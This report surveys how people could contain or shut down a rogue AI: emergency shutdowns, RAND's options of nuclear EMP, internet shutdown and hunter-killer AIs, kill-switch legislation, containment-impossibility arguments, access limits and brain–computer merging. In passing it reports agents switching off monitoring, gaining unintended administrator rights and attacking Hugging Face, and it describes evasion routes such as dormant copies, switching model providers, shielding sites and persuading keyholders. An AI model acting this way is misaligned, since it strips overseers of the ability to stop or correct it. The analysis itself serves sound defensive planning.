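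The harm from containment can rise sharply once backup supplies run out. Suppose a hospital has enough fuel to run its generators for four days. A two-day power cut means cancelled operations and a lot of stress for the staff. If the power is still out on the fifth day, patients on ventilators start to die unless someone can move them or deliver fuel. The time it takes to neutralise the system therefore affects how many people die from containment.

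A shutdown can also slow neutralisation. Investigators need electricity and communications to search for copies of the AI, and a company can't send a software fix to computers that are offline. Responders may need to keep a separate network running, or reconnect a few machines at a time under close supervision.

These harms put pressure on officials to lift containment early. If a rogue AI stopped all visible activity, that pressure would increase, because people would be suffering from the shutdown and could see no sign of the threat. Narrower measures are easier to maintain. Closing only the data centres that can run a large model would interrupt many services, but water and electricity could continue if their control systems did not depend on those data centres.

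### Conditions for a safe restart

Before restarting anything, responders need to find out how the system escaped and close that route. They also need to cancel the logins it used and remove any accounts it created, since new agents could use them. They should have searched for remaining copies at least twice, using different methods, and found none. The monitoring tools should come from a source the AI could not have altered, because agents have already switched off monitoring inside OpenAI.

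Gruetzemacher recommends restarting computers in a "safe mode" with limited functions and keeping them there until responders have verified that the threat is gone. He suggests that AI data centres might need a safe mode designed for loss of control. Operators could then restore connections in stages and keep the ability to cut them again. Even if people got their networks back quickly, he would consider the recovery inadequate if power had become concentrated in a few hands or people could no longer change course.

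Reconnecting a network without incident is reassuring only if a surviving copy of the AI would have revealed itself. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a copy survived. They reconnect the network in three stages, and each stage has a 90% chance of exposing an active copy. If no stage exposes one, the probability that a copy survived falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 30% chance that a surviving copy would stay dormant throughout, the probability falls only to about 23%. Adding more stages would barely reduce it, because a dormant copy would go undetected in those too.

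Officials could not keep an entire country offline over that remaining 23%. They could restore hospitals, water, food deliveries and payments first, and release last the hardware that the system needs to run. If the model can run only on rare servers, most of normal life could resume while those servers stayed off or under guard. If it can run on home computers, officials could not isolate it this way and would have to rely on repaired software and continued searches.

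## Last-resort measures: electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown and AI against AI

If a rogue AI could run on ordinary computers around the world, guarding a few rare servers would not contain it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures the United States might then take quickly and alone: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools that attack the rogue AI. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Vox in *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people put forward such "wild options" without asking whether they would work.

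He leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, and local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He also leaves out microwave weapons and physical strikes on power supplies and computers, because he thinks they would be difficult to use worldwide. In his extreme scenario, the AI can survive without human maintenance, has spread across the world or soon will, and threatens people on a vast scale. Officials already know this, so he sets aside the problem of finding out who or what is responsible.

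### A nuclear explosion in space

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 km above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, some 1,450 km away, burglar alarms went off, circuit breakers opened and more than 300 streetlights failed, according to HDIAC, a US defence information centre. The explosion also left energetic electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, and these caused several satellites to fail early, according to The Black Vault's *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack*.

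Radiation from such an explosion knocks electrons loose in the upper atmosphere, and their motion produces an electromagnetic pulse. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) describes the pulse's three parts. E1 rises within about 2.5 nanoseconds to as much as 50,000 volts per metre on the ground and can damage electronics. E2 resembles a nearby lightning strike. E3 is slower and, like a severe solar storm, can damage transformers and make the voltage on a power grid collapse.

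Vermeer concentrates on E1. At full strength it would induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which could destroy small components, and longer cables would pick up more. Beyond a certain size, a bigger bomb hardly strengthens the pulse, and the height of the explosion matters more. A warhead generally has to explode below 100 km to produce the strongest field on the ground, but at that height the field exceeds 75% of its maximum only over about 100,000 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of roughly 180 km. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be separated by pauses of unknown length while the atmosphere recovered.

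Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows cuts the field to a tenth, so the one-centimetre wire would pick up about 50 volts, and concrete and masonry also give some protection. Vermeer thinks large data centres may be especially well shielded. He doubts that anyone could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. Starfish Prime is a poor guide because it exploded so high up and modern electronics are so different. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that shielding adds 10% to the cost of a ground system if designed in from the start and 20% if added later. A rogue AI that expected a pulse and could order construction work might therefore protect a few important sites quite cheaply.

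The pulse could also cut off the AI's electricity, but experts disagree about how badly it would damage the grid. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which US utilities support, estimated that E1 could disrupt or damage 5% to 15% of the digital relays that protect transmission lines. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that a blackout across several states is possible, but that the findings do not support predictions of nationwide blackouts lasting years. The study did not cover power stations or local distribution. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) objects that relying on the study would leave the grid without effective protection. If EPRI underestimated the damage, a pulse would cut off more of the AI's power but also cause people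 more harm.

Retaliation may be the biggest obstacle. Other nuclear powers might fire back because the launch would look like the start of a nuclear war. The United States could explain its purpose beforehand, but other governments would have to believe it, and an AI with access to official communications might learn of the plan. Vermeer assumes that the United States could find enough weapons for a short list of targets, such as one country's data centres. But cutting the power to those data centres would do far less harm. A pulse would make sense only if nobody could cut the power, the other nuclear powers accepted the attack, and the pulse harmed the AI more than it harmed people. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all his conditions would hold.

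### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself and for its copies to work together, but it would not delete any of them.

The internet consists of roughly 200,000 networks, which exchange information about the addresses they can reach through a system called the Border Gateway Protocol. If the largest providers all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and no public list names them all. Monitoring systems might also reverse the change automatically. A more secure version of the protocol relies on digital certificates from five regional registries. These registries could serve as central points of control, but few networks have adopted the secure version. A capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks it controlled.

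The domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, is more centralised. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers store recent answers. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail only about a day after the system was shut down. In that time, a rogue AI could save the numerical addresses it needed. He considers disabling the system the most practical way to shut down the internet, but people need the system much more than an AI does.

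Cutting physical connections would be harder for the AI to get around. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents, and networks meet at large exchanges in cities such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London. But there are over 600 cables, active or planned, and more than 1,000 exchanges, as well as satellites and companies' private links. Vermeer thinks complete disconnection is physically impossible in the time available. He thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, though much of it could still travel by slower routes.

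Losing the main cables could greatly slow the spread of a large model while its existing copies went on exchanging plans. If the model's weights take up one terabyte, sending a copy takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days over a satellite link at 10 megabits per second. A page of text would still arrive over the same satellite link in a fraction of a second, and a small model of ten gigabytes would take only a little over two hours.

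As well as interrupting food deliveries and payments, a shutdown could affect traffic control, emergency services, military operations and some industrial control systems.

### Programs that hunt or crowd out a rogue AI

Defenders could release AI tools that work against the rogue AI inside the computers it has reached, instead of damaging the infrastructure. Vermeer describes two kinds, neither of which exists yet.

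"Digital vermin" would be programs that spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to modify themselves to survive in new systems and compete with an intelligent opponent. They would also slow down every other program on the computers they infected, including computers in hospitals. The idea comes from Edward Geist of RAND, who originally used the term for digital organisms that had escaped from simulations into real computers.

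Defenders could build in a kill switch for use after the crisis, but Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Self-modification could also break the switch. If a million copies are running and the switch is broken in one out of 10,000, about 100 will survive when defenders use it, and those can make more copies that nobody can switch off.

A "hunter-killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. It would have to break into computers and defeat an opponent that adapts, while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that no system could do all of this. A hunter that waited for permission at every step might be too slow, while one that could plan and act freely would have many of the abilities that made the rogue AI dangerous. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be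 persistent and cooperative, traits a hunter would also need.

Defenders could give a hunter AI whole data centres, whereas a rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered machines. This advantage could make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control, though it would be smaller if the rogue AI had already taken over data centres.

A hunter would also have to distinguish the rogue AI from legitimate programs. If the rogue AI were a copy of a commercial model, businesses might be running the same weights for ordinary work. The hunter would then have to judge each copy by what it was doing, and mistakes could shut down services people need.

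In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher, who also peer-reviewed the RAND paper, suggests that such tools would be more useful for removing an AI than for containing it, because they cannot immediately cut off its power or network. Using a hunter inside a network that responders have already isolated would also limit the damage if they lost control of the hunter.

### How the options compare

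The ratings in this table are judgements based on Vermeer's analysis, which gives no scores or probabilities.

| Option | Speed | Coverage | Reversibility | Collateral harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Immediate for each explosion, with pauses between them | About 100,000 km² per explosion at high strength | Low, because people must repair or replace damaged equipment | Damaged electronics, blackouts, possibly nuclear war |
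| Internet shutdown | Potentially fast for routing, about a day for domain names, much slower for physical connections | Most traffic at best, with private and satellite links remaining | High for routing and domain names, low for damaged cables | Loss of payments, communications and other essential services |
| AI against AI | Unknown, since nobody has built the tools | Potentially any connected computer they can enter | Depends on whether people can stop the tools | Slow or damaged computers, possibly a second rogue AI |

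Vermeer suggests combining the measures. Defenders could release AI tools first, then restrict the internet, and keep an electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. But the measures could interfere with each other. A shutdown might cut the tools off from the people directing them and from computers they had not yet searched, and a pulse could destroy the data centres they ran on.

He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. He considers AI tools more promising, but they are highly speculative. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and making it a high priority to prevent one.

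Other responses might still work. Vermeer calls his study preliminary, and it covers only three options. He considered only measures that one country could take alone, which excluded coordinated shutdowns of data centres. Such shutdowns could be more precise, and he says that planning local and national responses in advance might make them possible. His scenario also assumes that the AI can keep running without human maintenance, which no system is known to be able to do. An AI that still needed technicians and power-station workers would be vulnerable to slower measures.

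### When a partial measure buys useful time

Gruetzemacher points out that even a partial network shutdown can disrupt an AI, although the AI would probably continue to spread. Whether the delay justifies the harm the shutdown causes depends on what people can do in that time.

Suppose there are 10,000 copies of an AI, the number doubles every day, and engineers need six days to fix the flaw that lets them spread. Without restrictions on the internet, there will be 640,000 copies by then. If restrictions increase the doubling time to three days, there will be only 40,000. If removing each copy and repairing the damage costs $100,000, the restrictions save $60 billion. They are worthwhile if they cost less than $10 billion a day over the six days.

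But the restrictions may also slow the engineers. If the fix takes 12 days, there will be 160,000 copies, and the saving falls to $48 billion, or $4 billion for each day of restrictions. If it takes 18 days, there will be 640,000 copies again and the restrictions will have saved nothing. Restrictions help only if they slow the AI by a larger factor than they slow the people working against it.

If nobody can produce a fix, six days of restrictions delay the growth to 640,000 copies by only four days. The delay could still be valuable if it lets hospitals stock up on fuel or gives governments time to agree on a joint shutdown.

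### Kill switches closer to the source

Since the RAND paper came out, much of the debate has been about kill switches that act earlier and on a smaller scale. In USA TODAY's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Vermeer says that stopping an AI in one building could be "trivially easy", for instance by cutting the power. But Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says that an agent consists of a model and a small program that directs it, so if one company cuts off its model, the program can switch to another company's. Nguyen thinks only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee a stop, though Vermeer's analysis suggests that even this might fail. An agent that depends on companies' models is still easier to stop than one that carries its own weights, because those companies could agree to refuse its requests.

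Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told AFP in *Can We Shut Down AI?* that if AI spread a self-copying program, defenders would have to stop every copy at the same time, device by device. He also warned that cutting off computing power will become more disruptive as more institutions rely on AI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that no single switch will solve the problem, but that emergency shutdowns at several levels could deal with part of it.

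US lawmakers have proposed requiring such switches. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut those systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that in September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. That month California's governor asked a panel of experts to study emergency shutdowns.

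Such switches would be most useful in the first hours, while every copy is still in the developer's data centres. Even then, stopping the agent's program may not be enough. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports August advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may also need to block network access and cut the agent's connection to the computers running its model.

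## Whether outside control is impossible in principle, and what preparation changes

A kill switch can fail because an agent has moved to another company's model or because nobody presses the switch in time. Better engineering and planning could reduce both problems. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) makes the stronger claim that containing a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than the brightest people, is impossible in principle because of the limits of computing.

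### The computability argument

The argument starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Running the program may not settle this, because one that has not finished after a year might still finish the next day. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and the mathematician Alonzo Church independently showed that no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every program and every input.

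Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program, R, whose input, D, is the state of the world. People can contain the machine if they have a strategy that stops it from acting whenever it would harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker that always finishes and correctly decides whether running R on D would do harm. The proof shows that this checker can't exist:

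1. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates, so it cannot hurt anyone.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T finishes, so it is harmful if T finishes and harmless if T runs forever.
4. Give the new program to the checker. Its answer reveals whether T finishes.
5. T and I could be anything, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there is no such checker.

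For example, T could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and finish if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742 and still unproved, is that no such number exists. A program that runs this search and releases a poisonous gas when the search finishes is harmful only if the conjecture is false. A perfect checker would therefore have to settle the conjecture.

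To apply the proof to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program a computer can run, and that its input can include any such program. They add that no general test could even recognise a superintelligence. This follows from Rice's theorem, which extends the result to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

### What the result leaves open

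The proof rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent, so it applies equally to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, yet people are confident enough to use their phones. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory cannot answer that question.

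People can also solve particular cases without a procedure that solves them all. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. No general procedure can identify them. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 remaining five-state programs would run forever but could not prove it. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024.

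Engineers can make verification easier by restricting what a program may do. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has certain properties, already helps make train scheduling safe. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that to help with epidemics or climate change, a superintelligence would need an unrestricted programming language and information about the whole world. Their argument implies that people may have to give up some benefits for safety, but it doesn't show that safety is impossible.

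The proof requires the checker to approve every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. People could instead refuse to run anything they cannot prove safe. They would reject the Goldbach program because they can see the harmful step, and if the conjecture is true, they would lose nothing by rejecting it. They would give up much more by applying this rule to today's AI, because nobody can prove that a large language model is harmless in every situation.

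Cutting the power doesn't require predicting what a program will do. An operator can let a program run for an hour and then disconnect the computer without knowing whether the program would have finished. The operator could still act too late or miss a copy elsewhere, but neither problem follows from the theorem.

The proof still shows that no company can build an automatic filter that stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one through. A more intelligent AI supervisor would not solve this, since the proof covers every procedure a computer can carry out. People therefore have to decide which mistakes they would rather accept, and limit what a system can reach in case they misjudge it.

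### Yampolskiy's case against full control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never completely safe AI, and that partial safety is not enough when a failure could end humanity.

Part of the difficulty is that full control and full safety conflict. Yampolskiy gives the example of a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. If the car always obeys literally, it may stop in the middle of fast traffic. If it drives on to a safer place, it has overridden the order with its own judgement. Orders to a much more powerful system could also be ambiguous, contradictory or malicious, so Yampolskiy does not want such a system to follow them exactly. He thinks it would have to act more like an ideal adviser, but people have less control over a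 system the more it corrects their mistakes.

This conflict is real, and the off-switch game includes a version of it, in which a confident robot bypasses a human who makes mistakes. But people do not need complete control. A passenger may be happy for the car to choose where to stop as long as it stops. Chin and colleagues consider people to be in control if they can reliably reach their goals, which does not require machines to follow every order literally.

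Yampolskiy also points out that nobody has proved that the control problem can be solved, although computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it. The lack of a proof doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. He quotes Yudkowsky's objection that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, so one counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes proving mathematically that something is impossible from admitting "I can't see any way to do that."

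Yampolskiy studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to it would also work for weaker systems. That reasoning is sound, but even if people cannot control the strongest possible system, they may still be able to control a weaker one. Yampolskiy notes, for example, that engineers can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. He expects progress to force people to face the hardest case eventually, but they could decide not to build such a system.

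He writes that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". Taken literally, this is wrong, because reducing the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% would be an enormous improvement. But small yearly risks add up. A 1% risk every year amounts to a 63% risk over a century, and a 0.1% yearly risk to almost 10%. To keep the risk below 1% for the century, people would have to reduce it to about one in 10,000 a year. Safeguards that are good enough for most technologies could fall far short of that.

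### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Even a superintelligence would have limits. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, propose building defences on limits from computation, information theory and physics. They present this as a hypothesis and do not promise perfect protection. They aim to slow attacks, increase the resources they require and make them easier to notice, so that people have time to respond.

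One such limit protects secret messages. Suppose officials want to send the shutdown code 7305, and the sender and recipient already share the random digits 6928. The sender adds the two numbers digit by digit and drops any tens, which gives 3223. The recipient subtracts the random digits to recover the code. An AI that intercepts 3223 learns nothing about the code, however intelligent it is and however much computing power it has, because every four-digit code could have produced that message. The code 1111, for instance, gives 3223 with the random digits 2112.

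This method is called a one-time pad. It works only if the digits are random, secret and never reused. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains why even a superintelligence could not predict some physical processes. Tiny uncertainties in these processes grow until they have visible effects, and perfectly precise measurement does not seem possible. Such processes can therefore supply digits that the AI cannot predict.

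Officials in RAND's exercise identified a need for communications that rogue agents could not read, and the pad would help to meet it. But the pad only hides what a message says. An AI could change 3223 to 4223 in transit, and the recipient would read 8305. The AI could also steal the pad, or read the code from the computer someone typed it on.

Most encryption provides a weaker guarantee, because it depends on calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly, and a superintelligence might find a faster way. General results about hard problems offer little reassurance. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that these results mainly describe fully general solutions and have little bearing on the practical limits of AI. They are therefore weak grounds for claiming either that control is impossible or that it is guaranteed.

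Remote attacks are also limited because a program can affect a distant object only through some physical connection, such as a cable, a radio signal or a person. If officials keep a secret key on a computer with no network connection, inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals (a Faraday cage), an AI elsewhere cannot simply download it. But people can carry an attack to an isolated computer. The Stuxnet malware reached computers at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive.

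Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an AI might work through people, but argue that persuasion is uncertain and could expose the attempt. Requiring several people to approve an action makes such an attempt harder still. Suppose five people hold keys, an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of them, and officials have a 90% chance of reaching each of them within an hour. The table assumes that these chances are independent.

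| Keys needed | AI persuades enough people | Officials reach enough people |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring any three keys gives good protection without making the system much harder to use. But if a forged order from the president had a 5% chance of convincing all five people at once, none of these rules would bring the risk below 5%. The keyholders would need to confirm such an order separately, through channels the AI did not control.

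### Making recovery possible

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher proposes using such defences to make recovery possible in scenarios where people could otherwise never regain control, even if recovery would still be extremely costly. Planners would look for these scenarios and start with the easiest changes.

In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, all large power plants and grids have shutoffs that people operate by hand, so an AI that takes over the control software cannot keep the electricity on. For a data centre, the shutoff would also have to disconnect any backup generators. Gruetzemacher wants at least two people to authorise a restart in person. One person could then stop the system quickly, but an AI would have to deceive several people to start it again. However, an AI might trick one person into a needless shutdown, which would be a serious danger where lives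 depend on the supply.

He also suggests that robots should need regular authorisation from infrastructure that people control. Each robot could have a chip that cuts power to its motors unless it receives a new permission every day. The chip could check the permission's digital signature but not create one. An AI that took over the robot's software would lose the use of the motors when the last permission expired. If the authorities stopped issuing permissions, every robot with the chip would stop within a day, including any that people couldn't find.

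This would address many of the doubts participants in RAND's exercise had about stopping robots on a large scale. It would work only if manufacturers built the chips into the robots before the emergency. Even then, an AI could steal the signing key or get a factory to leave the chips out. A failure at the authorisation centre would also stop harmless robots. Permissions that lasted a week would make such failures less disruptive, but would give a rogue AI up to a week to use the robots.

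Reserves of food, medicine and fuel make it easier for officials to act against an AI, though they do not stop it. Suppose a ten-day power shutdown would prevent $2 trillion of damage if an alarm about an AI is real. Without reserves, the shutdown costs $500 billion, so it is worthwhile only if officials think there is more than a 25% chance that the alarm is real. If reserves reduce the cost to $100 billion, a 5% chance is enough. Officials could then act earlier, while there were fewer copies of the AI to remove. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings.

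He hopes that such preparation would also deter an AI from trying to take control. That depends on whether the AI believes officials would carry out a shutdown. A system that expected its developer to replace it soon might still take the risk.

### Limits on what agents can do

Developers and users can also give a system less to misuse. Stix and colleagues propose limiting three things: the deployment context (the task and setting in which the system works), its affordances (the means it has of affecting the world), and its permissions (what it may do with those means). They focus on these because researchers still understand too little about which abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control. This approach also avoids the problem that the computability proof exposes, since a company can limit a program's access without predicting everything the program might do.

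In the review of its purchasing agent, the wholesaler would first identify what else could fail if the agent did, such as food deliveries to hospitals. It would then ask whether the agent needs each of its tools. The agent has to place orders, but it does not have to rent servers or create new agents. Finally, the wholesaler would set the agent's permissions, for example by letting it buy only from listed suppliers and spend no more than $100,000 a day. At $40,000 an hour, an agent that missed a stop order would reach that limit after two and a half hours.

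Security engineers call this principle least privilege, which means that a program gets only the access it needs for its task. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes it among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, along with interruptibility, the ability of people to stop an agent while it is working.

The limits have to be outside the agent's reach. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights that nobody had meant to give them, so the wholesaler's bank should enforce the spending limit, not software the agent could change. Stix and colleagues warn that a future system might also manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access. Companies also have a commercial reason to loosen the limits, because an agent with more access can do more work.

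Stix and colleagues expect these pressures to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Solving alignment would not remove the danger, because a system with the right goals could still malfunction. They think that if society reaches this state, people will have to keep anything from triggering a loss of control indefinitely, through testing, monitoring, limits on use and emergency plans.

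### Whether there is too much to protect

One objection is that nobody can secure everything a superintelligence might use. Human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards on weapons, laboratories, water systems and vehicles. Hardening all of these would take years, while AI might improve much faster. A superintelligence could also invent a technology that the defences weren't designed to stop. Even if it can't break the laws of physics, it could greatly outperform people within them.

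Defenders do not have to secure everything equally well, though. Many attacks need the same things, such as computing power, electricity and access to machines, so protecting these can block several attacks at once. Suppose a takeover requires five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, which gives the whole attempt a 59% chance. If defenders reduce the chance for two of the steps to 30%, the overall chance falls to 6.6%.

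An AI that could keep trying unnoticed would probably succeed in the end, so detection matters as well. If each failed attempt has a 50% chance of exposing the AI, and people contain it as soon as they notice, its chance of eventually succeeding is 74% without the extra defences and 12% with them. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, the AI succeeds 58% of the time even with the defences. The reply to the objection is therefore strongest for systems that make noticeable mistakes, as the agents of 2026 did, and much weaker for systems that rarely fail visibly or can avoid the protected steps altogether.

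Gruetzemacher acknowledges further limits. His examples assume that systems secure today would also withstand a superintelligence, which is the hypothesis that Vermeer and Heitzenrater still want to test. Listing all the necessary protections would take great resources, and he does not know which organisation could manage the work. Many protections would achieve little unless most countries adopted them, since a rogue AI could use robots or power plants in countries with weaker rules.

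The speed of AI progress is a reason to start preparing early, because nobody can install hand-operated shutoffs or train spare staff during an emergency. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* recommends looking for "no regret" investments, which benefit society even if the new risk never appears. Food reserves and backup power would help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, and limits on agents' access would reduce the damage from everyday mistakes. Authorisation chips for robots are harder to justify this way, because most of their value depends on an emergency that may never happen.

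## Whether merging with AI would keep humans in control

Shutoffs, spending limits and authorisation chips act on an AI system from outside. Some technologists doubt that such controls can work for long, and want people to merge with AI instead. They imagine human minds and AI systems so closely connected that they act as one agent. AI could then become far more powerful than people are today without people losing control of it, because they would be part of it.

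### The argument for merging

OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post from 2017, called this "probably our best-case scenario". The argument has five premises:

1. AI will surpass people.
2. People cannot control such an AI from outside.
3. If people and AI remain separate and want the same things, they will come into conflict, and the weaker side will lose.
4. A person who merges with AI shares its power.
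5. The human part of the merged agent still sets the goals.

Altman states the first and third premises most directly. He expects superhuman AI unless humanity destroys itself first, and compares people and AI to two species that both want to be dominant. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, uses the first premise to argue for the fourth. Erler and Müller (2025) write in *AI as IA* that Musk thinks AI will make people obsolete unless they greatly augment themselves by merging with it, but that he has said much less about how this would happen.

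The policy writer Dean Ball comes closest to the second premise. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, he argues that governments could enforce hard limits on AI only through worldwide surveillance and force. He thinks augmenting human brains is probably the only way to keep up with AI. Yampolskiy also supports the premise, describing restrictions on a superintelligence's abilities as temporary at best.

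The second and third premises are forecasts. Nobody has proved that outside control must fail, and an AI that does not want to be dominant might have little to fight over, although instrumental convergence gives it a reason to want resources. Even if the first three premises are true, people who merge with AI stay in control only if the last two are also true.

Some supporters compare a merger to the origin of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that another cell took in more than a billion years ago, and today neither partner can live without the other. But the bacteria lost most of their genes, many of them to the cell's nucleus. People who merged with AI could similarly become indispensable to a larger system and be well supplied by it, while deciding almost nothing.

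### Implants, wearable devices and assistants

Altman thought a merger could mean electrodes in the brain or a very close friendship with a chatbot. Ball mainly expects devices that need no surgery, such as headphones that measure brain activity, and suggests that even a better user interface might be enough.

Someone who relies on an AI assistant can, at least in principle, close it or switch to another company's, whereas removing an implant takes an operation. But assistants can spread much faster than implants, because nobody has to decide to merge. A whole society could become dependent if people asked for advice a little more often each month.

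An assistant may also fail to make its user more capable. Erler and Müller point out that a calculator gives the right answer without improving anyone's arithmetic. Similarly, an assistant that runs a business may leave the owner no better at judging whether it does so well. She can use the assistant's power, but that is not enough to make the fourth premise true.

Brain–computer interfaces are meant to connect the brain more closely with a computer by reading its signals and, in some designs, also writing to it. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* reports that the company had 21 participants in January 2026 and has trials in four countries, but no regulator had approved its implant by the end of October. Only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted interface in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales*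 (2026).

Brain implants already have large benefits for people who cannot move or speak. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a patient with ALS, a disease that destroys muscle control, who used a speech implant every day for two years without researchers present. In *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (Brown University, 2026), participants type at home by attempting finger movements.

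None of this is a merger in Musk's sense. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine profile that shares Altman's title, Vance writes that Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, would have AI "fused right into his brain". But Arbaugh's electrodes only read activity in the part of his brain that controls movement, which lets him move a cursor.

Neuralink came a little closer to merging a human with AI in November 2026, when a participant used an implant to give commands to an agent based on Grok, an AI model from another of Musk's companies. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that only this participant has tested the prototype and that Neuralink has published no detailed figures on its speed or accuracy. The implant provided a new way to send commands, but the agent remained a separate program, just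 as it would be if the commands were typed.

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in its first funding round. Infobae notes that the company has not said publicly what its interface will be for. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announces that OpenAI has invested in the company and expects AI to infer users' intentions from limited and noisy signals.

Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted for decades that humans will merge with AI, has joined a company called Subsense. The company wants people to inhale tiny particles that would reach the brain, and a headset would use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. The headset Subsense displayed was a non-working mock-up, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

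### How fast a person can express a decision

Many supporters see the slow connection between people and computers as the main obstacle. After Neuralink's second implant, Musk predicted that its devices would beat the existing speed record "by orders of magnitude", quoted in Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Engineers measure this speed in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so choosing one of 1,024 equally likely options takes ten bits.

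Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* that "bandwidth" can mean three things. Interface capacity is how much neural activity a device can record. Decodable neural information is how much of that activity software can connect to something recognisable, such as a word or a movement. The third is how much a person can express, confirm or authorise, which is the smallest of the three and the one that matters for control.

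The three differ because a person's brain contains much that she does not mean to say. A word may be active in her brain because she is about to say it, is reading it, or is trying not to say it. A device might detect the word in each case, but it becomes her statement only if she confirms it. More electrodes can make the software's guesses more accurate without necessarily helping her decide faster.

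Jiang relies on a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that people doing very different tasks produce only about ten bits of relevant information per second. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few choices per second about which face to turn. Her fingers also make many fine adjustments, but these carry out a choice she has already made, so they add no relevant information.

The table compares this figure with current devices. Where a source gives words per minute, the conversion assumes five characters per word and only one bit per character, because readers can guess much of a text from context.

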